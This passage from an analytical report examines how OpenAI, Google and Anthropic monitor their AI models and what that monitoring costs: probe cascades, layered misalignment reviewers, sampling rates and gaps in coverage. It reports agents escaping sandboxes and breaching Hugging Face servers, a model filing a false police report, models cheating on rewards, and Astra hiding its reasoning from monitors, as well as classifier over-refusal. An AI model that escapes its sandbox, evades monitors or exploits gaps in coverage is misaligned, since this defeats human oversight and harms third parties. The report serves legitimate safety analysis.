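However, Anthropic has also published unflattering results, including the prototype's 44% refusal rate and a bug that let up to 128 tokens through after a classifier had flagged an answer. Its record is good evidence of what Anthropic built and thought worth running, but weaker evidence of what another developer would pay, because the overhead depends on the price of the served model and on having a small, capable model to fine-tune as the second stage.

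### Whether the probes went live

In their January 2026 paper, Cunningham and colleagues call the system with the probe "production-grade", but the only use on real traffic they describe is the shadow deployment. In a different abstract on the conference page, presumably an earlier one, they apply that term to the cascade without a probe and mention probes only as a technique they explored. Anthropic may therefore have been running the cascade without a probe in late 2025 while testing the probe alongside it.

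Later documents suggest that Anthropic deployed probes. Its July *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists "real-time classifier guards" among the protections against chemical and biological weapons, a phrase that could cover text classifiers, probes or both. NeuralTrust, which sells AI security products, says the model's safeguards against cyberattacks include a probe that screens activations across all traffic and escalates flagged conversations to a language-model classifier.

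That is the same design as in the shadow deployment, applied to a different danger. However, NeuralTrust's description is second-hand, and the company likens the design to the kind of product it sells. If the description is right, Anthropic probably also uses the probes on Claude Fable 5, because it writes that the two models have the same cyber safeguards, with one exception. By mid-2026, then, Anthropic was likely running probes on all traffic to at least two of its leading models.

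Refusals are the exception. Opus 5 lets all users look for vulnerabilities in source code, which helps people secure their own software, but still blocks them from looking for vulnerabilities in compiled programs. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Claude Opus 5* (2026) that the rate at which safety classifiers triggered on FrontierBench, a benchmark Anthropic uses to measure capabilities, fell from 42% to 5%. In an earlier post, *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), he complained that Fable 5 handed users over to the less capable Opus 4.8 on a sometimes comically broad range of biology questions.

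These figures are not comparable with the 0.05% from the shadow deployment, which covered ordinary traffic and a narrower set of dangers. They suggest that refusals can become a serious problem again when a developer extends its monitors to new subjects, even if the monitors still need little computation. Anthropic blocked fewer legitimate users after it changed the rules for Opus 5, and the change would have been worth making whatever the probe cost to run.

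## Monitoring in use at OpenAI, Google and Anthropic

Anthropic built its cascades mainly to stop customers from getting help with weapons. Developers also monitor their models' own behaviour, especially when a model works as an agent, carrying out long tasks by running code and using other tools. Between June and October 2026, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI each described how they do this internally. OpenAI's system begins with activation probes, but at all three companies language models that read text seem to do most of the monitoring. They usually do it after the agent has acted.

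### OpenAI's four layers

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (29 October 2026) describes a cascade of four layers, numbered 0 to 3, followed by a human response. Misalignment here means model behaviour that OpenAI does not want, such as deceiving people, acting without authorisation or rigging an evaluation.

Layer 0 consists of activation probes. NDTV Profit, an Indian business news outlet, reports that OpenAI tuned them to catch as many risky cases as possible, even if that means some false alarms.

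Layer 1 is a language model that reads the agent's recent conversation, chain of thought and tool use. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026), an article from a Spanish-language technology site, Layer 1 has the same context the agent had when it acted.

Layer 2 is another agent, which investigates whatever the reviewer flags. It can check what an evaluation was meant to test, read the first agent's whole history and run code in an isolated environment to examine evidence. OpenAI uses two kinds of investigator. Security investigators look for incidents that need someone to step in, such as an agent escaping its sandbox (the closed environment where it is supposed to work). Alignment investigators look for behaviour worth studying even if it poses no immediate danger.

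Layer 3 covers the most sensitive work: internal use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, evaluations, and reinforcement learning runs, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from rewards. It compares the transcript with network logs, system telemetry and information from earlier incidents. A network log can show a connection to an outside server even if the agent's transcript misdescribes what the agent did. The security investigator then decides whether to alert a person.

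The later layers can be thorough because they handle few cases. Suppose the reviewer flags one transcript in a thousand, and investigating it takes 100 times as much computation as reviewing it. Investigations then add only 10% to the computation used for review. Layer 1 probably uses most of the computation, so the total depends mainly on how much traffic reaches that layer.

Human attention is harder to expand. Diario TI reports that false alarms prevent OpenAI from paging staff round the clock for every workload. Only alerts from frontier training can page staff at any hour. Other alerts are limited to working hours, and paging is off for internal Codex traffic. Where paging is on, the most urgent alerts usually reach staff within 15 minutes. OpenAI is also working on a safeguard that would pause a workload if nobody dismisses a critical alert within 30 minutes. A company limited by false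 alarms may benefit more from a more accurate reviewer than from a cheaper one.

### Which traffic reaches the reviewer

OpenAI also sends the reviewer a random 5% of the traffic that the probes do not flag. According to Diario TI, the company is still evaluating whether the probes detect unfamiliar kinds of misalignment. A probe learns from examples, so it may well miss behaviour that resembles none of them.

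This sample adds a good deal to the reviewer's work. If the probes flag a share e of traffic, the reviewer reads

e + 0.05(1 − e).

With e at 5%, that comes to 9.75% of the traffic, nearly twice what the probes alone would send. With e at 1%, it is almost 6%, about six times what the probes alone would send. The reviewer reads at least 5% of the traffic however selective the probes are, so the probes can reduce the cost of review by a factor of 20 at most.

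In return, OpenAI can estimate how much the probes miss. The random sample covers a twentieth of the unflagged traffic. If the reviewer confirms 90 of the cases the probes flagged and finds one more in the sample, the best estimate is that the probes missed 20 cases and caught 82% of the total. Because the sample contained only one confirmed case, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 45% to 99%. The estimate also excludes any cases the reviewer fails to recognise.

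OpenAI sends frontier reinforcement learning runs and internal Codex traffic straight to the reviewer, without filtering them through the probes first. NDTV Profit attributes this to "the sensitivity of the probes", which is ambiguous. Sensitivity usually means the share of real cases a detector catches, so OpenAI may not trust the probes to catch enough of them in its riskiest traffic. The phrase could also mean that the probes flag too much of this traffic for filtering to save much. Probes may also become less accurate during a training run, because the model's weights keep changing after the probes are trained.

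OpenAI pays for a language model to review all of this traffic. Frontier training generates a great deal of text, so the cost is probably not trivial, though the amount is not public. This is good evidence that OpenAI will pay for a relatively expensive monitor where it considers the danger greatest. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI would accept the cost of probes, which it uses to save money on the remaining traffic.

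For training runs and Codex, the reviewer checks the agent at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarises its earlier work to free space in its context window (the text it can take in at once). OpenAI is moving towards checking at least every 30 minutes. Frequent checks catch problems sooner, but the reviewer must either reread the earlier transcript each time or keep it cached, which takes up accelerator memory while the agent works.

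OpenAI runs the reviews asynchronously, so the agent continues without waiting for a result, and the reviews add no direct delay to the time to first token (TTFT) or inter-token latency (ITL). Training does not have to wait for investigations either. When a monitor flags a training sample, OpenAI keeps the sample and leaves its reward unchanged, because a model that loses reward for incriminating reasoning may learn to hide it. The reviews still need accelerators, and a company that wants alerts within minutes cannot postpone them until demand is low.

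### How OpenAI's monitoring changed during 2026

OpenAI's system of March 2026 was much simpler. GPT-5.4 Thinking, one of its most capable models at the time, reviewed internal coding agents at maximum reasoning effort. The reviews began only after a session ended and covered the agent's tool use and reasoning, according to IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026). OpenAI said the system covered 99.9% of internal coding traffic. The more severe cases went to human review within 30 minutes.

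Kramár and colleagues pointed out that checking all of a model's traffic with an equally capable monitor can roughly double the computing cost. OpenAI accepted a similar increase for its employees' coding agents, which presumably handle much less traffic than ChatGPT. It has not done anything comparable for all of its customers.

By July, OpenAI had added a monitor that could intervene during a session. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) says the company had paused internal use of a model built to work alone for very long periods, after the model took unwanted actions that earlier tests had not predicted. The new monitor reads the whole task so far, because steps that look acceptable one at a time can add up to something nobody would approve. It can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether the model should continue.

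OpenAI tested the monitor and its other new safeguards by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. OpenAI describes the first version as deliberately conservative and has since tuned the system to interrupt people less often. Each false alarm uses an employee's time as well as computation.

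By October, OpenAI's monitoring extended well beyond coding. Diario TI reports that OpenAI monitors every reinforcement learning run, every evaluation and every environment with tool access for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, its flagship release of September 2026. The company also monitors all internal Codex traffic and most workloads of the models it considers more capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking. Outside reviewers found that coverage could fall short of what the companies intended. About 10% of the Codex traffic due for monitoring may have gone unreviewed between May and July, and METR, a nonprofit evaluator, also found areas of reduced coverage at Anthropic (Diario TI, 2026).

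OpenAI found that monitors based on GPT-5.6 Sol detected significantly more cases than those based on two sibling models, Terra and Luna. If Terra and Luna are cheaper to run, OpenAI could save money by switching to one of them, but it would detect fewer cases. Part of the difference arose because OpenAI had optimised the instructions for Sol, so a test with instructions optimised for each model might show a smaller loss. Diario TI notes that the post gives no detection rates, so outsiders cannot work out how much the extra computation improves detection.

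OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) divides the company's safeguards between three stages. During research, when OpenAI knows least about how a new model behaves, it relies most on sandboxes and monitoring. In the second stage, employees use the model for practical work. The model gets broader access, and its own alignment and system-level controls become more important. The third stage is release to outside users. OpenAI says it now monitors frontier models in most internal and external settings, including all internal deployments that use tools.

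A monitor also needs a way to stop what it detects. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes Control Room, a service that OpenAI introduced in November for its research infrastructure. Whenever a job needs output from a model, the serving software checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. Once a monitor has ordered a stop, further output ends within 35 seconds. The delay, which OpenAI is trying to eliminate, comes from a cache that helps the service handle the volume of requests. If Control Room fails, the software refuses every request, so OpenAI has accepted the risk that a fault in a safety system will halt its research.

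OpenAI also uses the same monitoring to measure its models' alignment. On 3 December, OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) listed monitoring during training and deployment alongside fixed tests and adversarial audits. Measuring alignment does not require reviewing every transcript, since a random sample can show whether a common problem is becoming rarer.

### The Hugging Face replay

In July 2026, agents in an internal cybersecurity evaluation at OpenAI escaped their sandbox and broke into servers belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had no misalignment monitors running on those evaluations. It later replayed the recorded behaviour with new monitors on. NDTV Profit reports that in the replay, the monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first left the sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face's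 systems.

The replay suggests that monitoring could have helped, but the test was made easier because OpenAI already knew about the incident when it strengthened the monitors. OpenAI also ran the replay itself, and nobody has published an independent check. No misalignment monitor was running in July, so the result does not show how much of the benefit came from using four layers rather than from having any monitor at all. A single language-model reviewer might have flagged the incident just as quickly.

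An incident at OpenAI in September is better evidence. During a training run, a model reached the internet from an environment that was supposed to be isolated. The monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report. The lost training time may have cost more than the monitoring did.

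If frontier training runs already skipped the probes in September, the reviewer caught this case without them. The published accounts of the replay do not credit any particular layer either. OpenAI's two main examples therefore support monitoring in general but do not show how much the probes contribute.

### OpenAI's customers

A version of the system covers customers who use tools with OpenAI's most capable models. These are the models above the Critical threshold for cybersecurity in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy on dangerous capabilities. *Misalignment monitoring*, OpenAI's guide for software developers, describes an asynchronous review of the model's reasoning and actions. The review applies to requests sent through one OpenAI interface, the Responses API, but not through another, Chat Completions, which has other safety checks.

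The system can stop a conversation only if the customer's software preserves context in a way that lets OpenAI link later requests to it. Otherwise, the customer may receive an alert, but the agent continues. Even when the system stops a conversation, an action may already have finished before the review did, and stopping does not undo it. Live monitoring could prevent this, but every action would have to wait for a review.

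The system can show the user what it found, and companies can route alerts to their own security teams. OpenAI does not routinely pass these cases to its own human reviewers, so much of the cost of human review falls on the customer. Privacy terms also limit what the monitor can read, since OpenAI retains no data under some customers' contracts. The guide gives no running cost and does not mention activations.

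### Google's probes and its monitor for agents

Google uses probes to detect misuse in user-facing versions of Gemini. The experiments by Kramár and colleagues that informed these probes concerned help with cyberattacks, so the probes presumably cover that risk and may cover others.

The paper omits most of what an outsider would need to estimate the running cost, including the share of Gemini traffic that the probes read, the escalation rate in live use and the overhead relative to serving Gemini. It also doesn't describe what happens when a live probe fires. The study's selected probe flagged 1% of ordinary requests. Google is unlikely to want to refuse that many, so its live probes probably use a stricter threshold, a second stage or both.

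Google has so far used other kinds of monitor for its agents. In June 2026, Google DeepMind published a plan that treats its own agents as possible insider threats, like employees who might abuse their access. Diario TI reports that an internal prototype reviewed about a million coding-agent tasks asynchronously and became the basis for a live monitor of Gemini Spark, one of Google's agents. Most of the behavior the prototype flagged came from misunderstandings or excessive zeal rather than hostile intent, which suggests that a person or another model has to sort through the flags.

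The plan proposes measuring how much activity a monitoring system covers, how well it detects problems and how quickly the company responds, but these measures do not include running cost. John "Four" Flynn, a Google DeepMind security executive, told *Fortune* that part of the plan was already in production, but the company has not said which part.

### Anthropic's internal review and what sampling misses

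Anthropic's risk report of August 2026, which covers the period up to 15 July, describes an automated system that reviews employees' use of Claude afterwards from stored transcripts. Diario TI reports that the monitors are weaker models than the ones they check. That presumably makes them cheaper to run, though they may also be less able to interpret what a stronger model is doing. A separate monitor searches training data for signs that a model earned rewards by cheating, and Anthropic says it does not train its models against this monitor.

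Anthropic says that most high-risk internal use happens where its monitoring system can read it, but gives no percentage. For some traffic, it reviews only a 0.2% sample. That traffic included the cybersecurity evaluations in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems.

Sampling is the simplest way to cap the cost of a monitor. The operator reviews a random share of traffic, and the cost is proportional to that share. For example, if reviewing all traffic took a quarter as much computation as running the agents, reviewing 0.2% of it would add 0.05% to the agents' computation. Because the operator sets the share, the cost per token of traffic stays the same even during an attack, whereas in a cascade it rises with the number of suspicious cases.

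The drawback is that a random sample is no more likely to include dangerous transcripts than harmless ones. If an incident is spread over k transcripts and the operator samples each independently, the chance of reviewing at least one is

1 − (1 − s)ᵏ.

At a review rate of 0.2%, Anthropic has a 1 in 500 chance of reviewing an incident confined to a single transcript. If the incident spans 100 transcripts, the chance of reviewing at least one of them is 18%. At the 5% rate that OpenAI applies to unflagged traffic, the chance would be 5% for one transcript and over 99% for 100. These figures assume that the reviewer recognises every incident it reads.

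Sampling is better for measuring common problems than for catching rare ones. A 0.2% sample of a million transcripts contains 2,000, including about 20 examples of a behaviour that occurs in 1% of transcripts. If a behaviour never appears in the sample, it could still occur in up to about 1,500 of the million, at 95% confidence. A developer who wants to catch rare events therefore needs to sample dangerous work more heavily, or use a probe to choose what to review, since even a mediocre probe would choose better than chance.

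Reviewing afterwards also delays the response. Diario TI describes human review at Anthropic as running days behind. It cites a case from *The Hacker News* in which a model sent a false report to the Philadelphia police on 18 July 2026 and Anthropic discovered it on 28 September, 72 days later. It is unclear whether sampling contributed to the delay. A cheap probe that ran on every transcript could shorten such delays, provided someone acted on its alarms.

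### Coverage, timing and published cost

The table compares these systems with the probe cascade that Anthropic tested on customer traffic. Only the cascade has a published estimate of its cost as a share of serving cost.

| System | What the monitor reads | Traffic covered | Live or afterwards | Published running cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, internal coding agents, March 2026 | Conversation, reasoning and tool use | 99.9% of internal coding traffic, by OpenAI's count | After the session | None reported |
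| OpenAI, Layer 0 probes, October 2026 | Activations | Monitored internal traffic except frontier training and Codex | Flags go to asynchronous review | None reported |
| OpenAI, Layer 1 reviewer, October 2026 | Conversation, reasoning and tool use | All monitored frontier training and Codex traffic; elsewhere, flagged cases and 5% of the rest | Asynchronous, during the task | None reported |
| OpenAI, customers' agents | Reasoning and actions | Tool use through the Responses API, on the most capable models | Asynchronous; can stop some conversations | None reported |
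| Google, Gemini misuse probes | Activations | Some user-facing versions; share not stated | Not stated | Only relative to a language-model classifier, in experiments |
| Google, coding-agent prototype | Records of agents' tasks | About a million tasks; share not stated | Asynchronous | None reported |
| Google, Gemini Spark monitor | Not stated | Not stated | Live | None reported |
| Anthropic, internal review, August 2026 | Transcripts | Most high-risk use, by Anthropic's account; 0.2% of some traffic | Afterwards | None reported |
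| Anthropic, probe cascade, shadow deployment | Activations, then text | Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic for a month | Ran on real traffic without blocking | About 1% of serving cost, projected for Claude Opus 4.0 |

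## Why developers pay for monitoring, and why they hold back

In August 2026, ten weeks before OpenAI described its four layers of monitors, its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimated the overhead of its internal monitoring at "roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored". This is far above the 1% that Anthropic projects for its probe cascade. OpenAI says it was already using this much compute for monitoring, which is better evidence than a promise because accelerators busy with monitoring cannot train or serve anything else. However, the figure is the company's own estimate, and it published no breakdown.

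### What the 20% covers

The August system already used activation probes as its first stage. They ran at every generated token and passed suspicious cases to language models. The probes probably account for little of the 20%, since well-built ones slowed servers by a few percent at most in benchmarks. A reviewing model that cost as much per token as the agent would use up the whole 20% by reading a fifth of the traffic. OpenAI will therefore pay a good deal for monitoring, but most of that money probably goes to models reading text.

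The 20% overhead applies only to the inference that OpenAI monitors, which is less than some commentators assumed. OpenAI requires this monitoring for reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. On 7 August it added all use of Astra with tools. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* describes the requirement as covering all Astra inference, which is broader than OpenAI's own wording. If OpenAI monitors a share m of its inference, the overhead on all of it is 20% × m, or 2% if it monitors a tenth and 10% if it monitors half. The company has not disclosed m. The journalist Alex Heath (2026), in *Will Anthropic slow down?*, calls the overhead "a substantial compute tax" but notes that it applies only to monitored inference. Reinforcement learning also uses computation to update the model's weights,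 so monitoring should increase the total computation in a training run by less than 20%.

The 20% is an estimate of the current system's cost, and OpenAI does not present it as a limit. OpenAI might accept more for a better monitor, or look for savings now that it has measured the cost. It says the cost varies substantially between workloads, so it evidently accepts more than 20% on some.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Heath that the company had "shifted a lot of compute" to alignment research and the new monitoring systems, in remarks that Mowshowitz quotes. Altman gave no amount, so his remark is consistent with either a large or a small m. According to The Next Web, an OpenAI spokesperson told *The Register* that the cost belongs to internal research and that the company will not pass it on to customers. OpenAI has therefore shown that it will pay for monitoring as a research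 expense, but not that it would add a fifth to the cost of serving ChatGPT.

### Safeguards as a condition of continuing

A developer may have little choice but to pay for monitoring if its own rules require safeguards for a valuable model. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* rules out deploying a model with High capability in a dangerous field until the company has sufficiently reduced the risks. At the next level, Critical, it also requires safeguards during development, even if OpenAI plans no release. Monitoring is expensive, but OpenAI earns no customer revenue from a model it cannot release.

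OpenAI had to apply the second rule in August. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company could not rule out that Astra was Critical in cybersecurity, and said it would slow development until it had the right safeguards. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, partly to extend monitoring to more of its research. Earlier that summer, it had paused employees' access to its long-running model and restored limited access only after adding a monitor that reads the whole task.

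The August pause gives a rough idea of what monitoring is worth to the company. Suppose monitoring lengthens a training run by 20%, which is probably too high. Ten weeks of training would then take twelve, and the extra two weeks would equal the length of the pause. If monitoring prevented one such pause for every ten weeks of training, it would save as much time as it added, even without counting other benefits. However, monitoring can also lead to pauses. OpenAI's monitors caught the model that reached the internet in September, and the company then halted training for 11 days. Without the monitors, the run might have continued with the model still able to reach the internet.

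A voluntary framework binds a company only as long as the company intends to keep it. OpenAI's leadership can reject its internal safety advisers' recommendations, though a board committee oversees those decisions, and OpenAI said in August that it would revise the framework. So far, the changes have moved towards more monitoring. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, a full argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable, as in aviation or nuclear power.

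OpenAI calls safety cases an aspiration. Its first guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and the investigation of misalignment incidents. Monitoring is one of the three safeguards OpenAI named in August, so it presumably counts as a technical safeguard. It also supports investigations, because a company cannot investigate incidents it never detects. By 18 November, OpenAI had written that it had introduced safety cases and that its requirements were slowing model releases. A safety case that relied on monitoring would also need evidence of how much misbehaviour the monitors catch, and the testing would require extra computation and staff time.

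### Incidents, liability and the law

The Hugging Face incident gave OpenAI a selfish reason to monitor. Diario TI reports that the agents also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. The security researcher Joshua Saxe, whom Mowshowitz quotes, attributes the August pause to ordinary self-interest, since models that hack their containers are less useful and expose the company to legal liability. Mowshowitz gives OpenAI more credit, but he agrees that it was hurting its own business by investing so little in oversight.

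Self-interest is a fairly dependable motive for paying for monitoring while models visibly misbehave. It would weaken if the incidents stopped, even if they stopped only because the models had become better at avoiding detection. It also applies more to a developer's own agents than to misuse by customers. When a customer uses a model in an attack, most of the damage falls on the victim, and the developer is harmed only through lawsuits, regulation or lost reputation.

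The order of events suggests that incidents influenced OpenAI more than legal duties did. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), published in May, explains how the company's practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The framework applies to OpenAI's released models and, in some cases, to internal use, where the risk is that a model evades oversight. Two months later, OpenAI was running cybersecurity evaluations without misalignment monitors, and it extended its monitoring only after the breach.

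OpenAI also says that some of its internal practices go beyond current legal requirements, so compliance alone does not explain what it spends. How much a law adds to running costs depends heavily on its wording. A duty to assess risks and publish the results takes staff time but hardly any accelerator time, and an audit has a cost each time it is done. Only a duty to run a monitor, or to achieve something that requires one, adds a cost to every request.

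### What else the accelerators could do

If a developer cannot get enough accelerators, the real cost of monitoring is the value of what it would otherwise have done with them, which is higher than the rental price. *Sam Altman Admits OpenAI Undershot Compute*, a newsletter's summary of an interview (Podcast Alpha, 2026), reports that Altman said in July that OpenAI had "badly undershot" its need for computation. He also said that OpenAI had dropped its video generator, Sora, to free computation for coding, although he thought Sora would have been very successful. A company that drops a promising product for lack of accelerators gives up something of similar value when it uses accelerators for monitors.

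This favours monitors that use less compute, but not always probes over text classifiers. A probe frees accelerators if it lets a developer run its language-model reviewer on only a tenth of the traffic. But if the reviewer has to run on all the traffic anyway, as it does for OpenAI's frontier training, adding a probe uses slightly more accelerators.

Engineers are scarce too. OpenAI says stricter isolation of its research systems took substantial engineering work and caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". When it published its account in August, engineers still had to move a significant number of Astra workloads to the new environments. This work concerned sandboxes and networks, but the same teams probably have to build and maintain the monitors.

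An OpenAI employee who posts under the name roon raised two further objections, which Mowshowitz quotes. The first is that people who read many false or minor alarms eventually stop looking. The second is that monitors run on software that sometimes fails, so the operator has to decide whether to run the model unmonitored or stop it when the monitor is down. If the operator stops it, a monitor that works 99.9% of the time would take the service offline for almost nine hours a year. OpenAI accepted this risk for its research with Control Room, but customers who pay for a reliable service may be less willing to accept outages.

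Live monitoring can also slow agents considerably. An agent that makes 200 tool calls and waits two seconds for a check on each would take nearly seven minutes longer to finish. OpenAI avoids most of this delay by reviewing agents asynchronously. Wrongly blocked answers are harder to avoid than delays on a service with many users. Anthropic's shadow deployment flagged 0.05% of queries. At that rate, a service with a billion queries a day would block 500,000 of them, and most of the people affected would have done nothing wrong.

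Developers are also limited in what they can do with the findings. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, asked OpenAI whether stopping misbehaving agents in training would teach the model to fool the monitors. Micah Carroll of OpenAI replied that the company was trying to be careful but had many details to settle. Mowshowitz expects strong pressure inside OpenAI to get more from a 20% overhead than protection against the worst cases. The obvious extra use is to train the model on what the monitors find, but this is also the use most likely to make the monitors unreliable. OpenAI later adopted a policy of leaving the rewards of flagged samples unchanged, which gives up part of the return on its spending.

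### Rivals that do not pay

OpenAI's August pause was an informal test of whether one company will bear such costs alone. A few days earlier, Anthropic had published a risk report arguing that it did not need to pause work on its most capable models as long as its safeguards held. The Next Web adds that OpenAI did not expect to make a profit before 2030 and was preparing to go public. Heath suspects investors would have reacted strongly if OpenAI had already been public.

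OpenAI nevertheless extended its monitoring in the autumn. It also held back GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after the model did not reliably keep to its authorised tasks in tests. The cancelled release is stronger evidence than anything Altman said, because cancelling is costly and outsiders can see that it happened.

But the test was easy in some respects, because even with the added monitoring OpenAI could still sell its most capable model, GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September. Anthropic declined to pause, but it also monitors its models. Heath suggests that its alignment work might have been ahead of OpenAI's, or that its models might have been less capable and not yet shown the same problems. Neither explanation would mean that Anthropic had refused to pay for monitoring. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an AI safety group, told Axios that OpenAI's effort looked genuine, but that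 whether it lasted would depend on market pressure and on how hard alignment is to verify.

OpenAI doubts that unilateral restraint is enough. In an essay on the company's website, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, promised that OpenAI would withhold further scaling on its own if necessary, but wrote that broader interventions are required. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for government measures that "shift incentives". According to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*, the company argues in another post that international standards would help solve collective action problems, in which everyone would gain from restraint but each party does better by leaving it to the others.

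In December, OpenAI proposed that developers agree to show that their safeguards are adequate before they take models past certain levels of ability. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), a summary produced with AI assistance, the company wants the first check to focus on how well people can monitor a model. It has not settled the threshold or how a developer would pass the check. The company argues that a developer who holds back alone can fall behind.

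Most of that disadvantage comes from pauses and delayed releases rather than from the monitors' running cost. If two companies have the same number of accelerators and probes add 1% to the compute one of them needs, that company can do about 1% less other work. The difference would be hard to notice in a race where either may be months ahead. If monitors add 20% to the compute needed for half its inference, it can do about 9% less. A company might accept that for a while, but it would have good reason to want its rivals under the same rule.

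### Astra's reasoning becomes harder to read

Developers also compete to make their models' reasoning cheaper, which may make the models harder to monitor. An opinion column in the Indian newspaper Mint says that GPT-6 Astra reportedly uses recurrent depth, meaning that a token passes through some of the same layers several times before the model produces its output. The model can therefore do more work on each token and write out fewer intermediate steps. The column argues that such models could be more powerful and cheaper to run, which gives their developer a commercial advantage, but also harder for people to check.

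OpenAI's tests support the second part of that argument, though they do not show that recurrent depth was the cause. OpenAI ran more than 13,000 tasks to test whether models can alter their written reasoning when instructed to, according to the Indian newspaper Financial Express, which cites Astra's system card. When the reasoning ran to between 750 and 1,250 tokens, Astra managed this 60.9% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol managed it in 16.1% of cases, and the older GPT-5.5 Thinking in only 1.7%. A high score is a bad sign in OpenAI's view, because a model that controls its reasoning can also leave things out of it.

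Astra sometimes wrote much less reasoning when OpenAI told it that a monitor was reading. In some successful simulated attacks at the highest reasoning settings, it wrote no reasoning and made only tool calls, so a chain-of-thought monitor would have only the actions to read. Astra became even harder to monitor when researchers told it to evade monitoring.

These tests were deliberately adversarial, and other results were more reassuring. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, Astra produced about half as many serious misalignment flags as Sol. Astra may behave better, but if the monitors relied partly on the model's reasoning, some of the drop could also come from misbehaviour they no longer recognise.

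The LessWrong post *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI as writing that if future models decline in the same way, it would probably soon be much less confident that its current systems could detect many kinds of misbehaviour. OpenAI was studying whether it could reverse the change in later training runs. GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, did not reverse it. Mowshowitz reports from its system card that the newer model is better than its predecessor at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests. Meanwhile, OpenAI had expanded its monitoring of misaligned behaviour.

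### The monitorability tax

A developer could instead pay to keep a model's reasoning readable. The OpenAI paper *Monitoring monitorability* compares a larger model that reasons briefly with a smaller model that reasons for longer. The smaller model can match the larger one's ability and is easier to monitor, but it uses more computation overall. OpenAI calls this extra computation a monitorability tax.

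This trade can be expensive. Take an invented example in which the smaller model has a third as many parameters but has to write five times as many tokens. Ignoring attention, it uses 5/3 as much computation, a tax of 67%. A chain-of-thought monitor that had added 15% to the cost of serving the original model would also have five times as much to read, and would add 75% of that original cost. The total cost, including monitoring in both cases, would be about 2.1 times what it was before. A milder trade would cost less, but the tax applies to the served model's own computation, which is the largest part of the bill.

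The paper also reports ways to spend more on the monitor instead. Letting a weak monitor reason for longer improves its ability to check a strong agent. So does asking the agent follow-up questions and giving its further reasoning to the monitor. Each increase in the monitor's reasoning helps more when the monitor can read the agent's chain of thought. If the chain of thought stops being informative, a company will get less detection for the extra money it spends on monitors.

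OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability*, a summary of this work from before Astra's release, found that most frontier reasoning models were fairly easy to monitor and that reinforcement learning at the scale of the time did not make them meaningfully harder to monitor. Astra has made that finding look outdated. OpenAI still released Astra, and then a successor that was harder to monitor in some tests. It may be paying some of the tax in ways it has not described, but both releases suggest that it would rather spend on monitoring the model it wants than serve one that is easier to monitor.

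### Whether activations become more valuable

If models' written reasoning becomes less informative, a developer should be willing to pay more for a monitor that does not depend on it. A probe can read the activations behind a tool call even if the model wrote no reasoning first. Anthropic's natural language autoencoders also detected unstated suspicion in Claude Opus 4.6 that it was being tested.

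Recurrent depth need not increase a probe's compute relative to the model's. If a token passes through the same layers four times and the probe reads every pass, the probe's arithmetic grows about fourfold, but so does the model's in those layers. A system that stores activations would have to handle about four times as much data per token, so scoring them as they appear would be even more important. The probe might also need separate training for each pass, because the same layer may represent different things on different passes.

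The monitorability tax suggests how much an activation monitor could be worth. If the alternative raised serving costs by 67%, a developer should prefer an activation monitor that raised them by 5% or even 20%, provided it caught about as much misbehaviour as a reader of the longer reasoning would. It is uncertain whether it would catch that much. OpenAI already uses probes as the first layer of its system but still lists activation monitoring among the alternatives it is investigating, so it evidently does not yet regard the probes as a substitute for readable reasoning. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* reports that the company's frontier training runs skip the probes.

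Developers also rely on readable reasoning to train and check probes. Training requires examples of misbehaviour, and a model's written reasoning is one of the easiest places to find them. Flagged cases then have to be verified. At OpenAI, the Layer 1 reviewer does this first, and it also checks the random sample of unflagged traffic. If the reasoning is uninformative, the reviewer may clear cases that the probe was right to flag, and the company would underestimate how much the probes miss. Weaker chain-of-thought monitoring therefore makes a good activation monitor more valuable, but also harder to build and test.

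## What monitoring costs in money, and how much cheaper it must become

Outside customers can already buy activation monitoring, so it has a market price. In October 2026, a monitor that the interpretability company Goodfire built for Kimi K3, an open-weight model, reportedly cost $51 for 1,500 sessions on the hosting service Baseten, or 3.4 cents per session. Having a cheaper language model check every step reportedly cost $233, or 15.5 cents per session, 4.6 times as much. A later report puts the Goodfire monitor's price at $185 per million exchanges. The two prices for the monitor agree if a session contains about 184 exchanges, which is possible for a long agent task, but they may refer to different versions.

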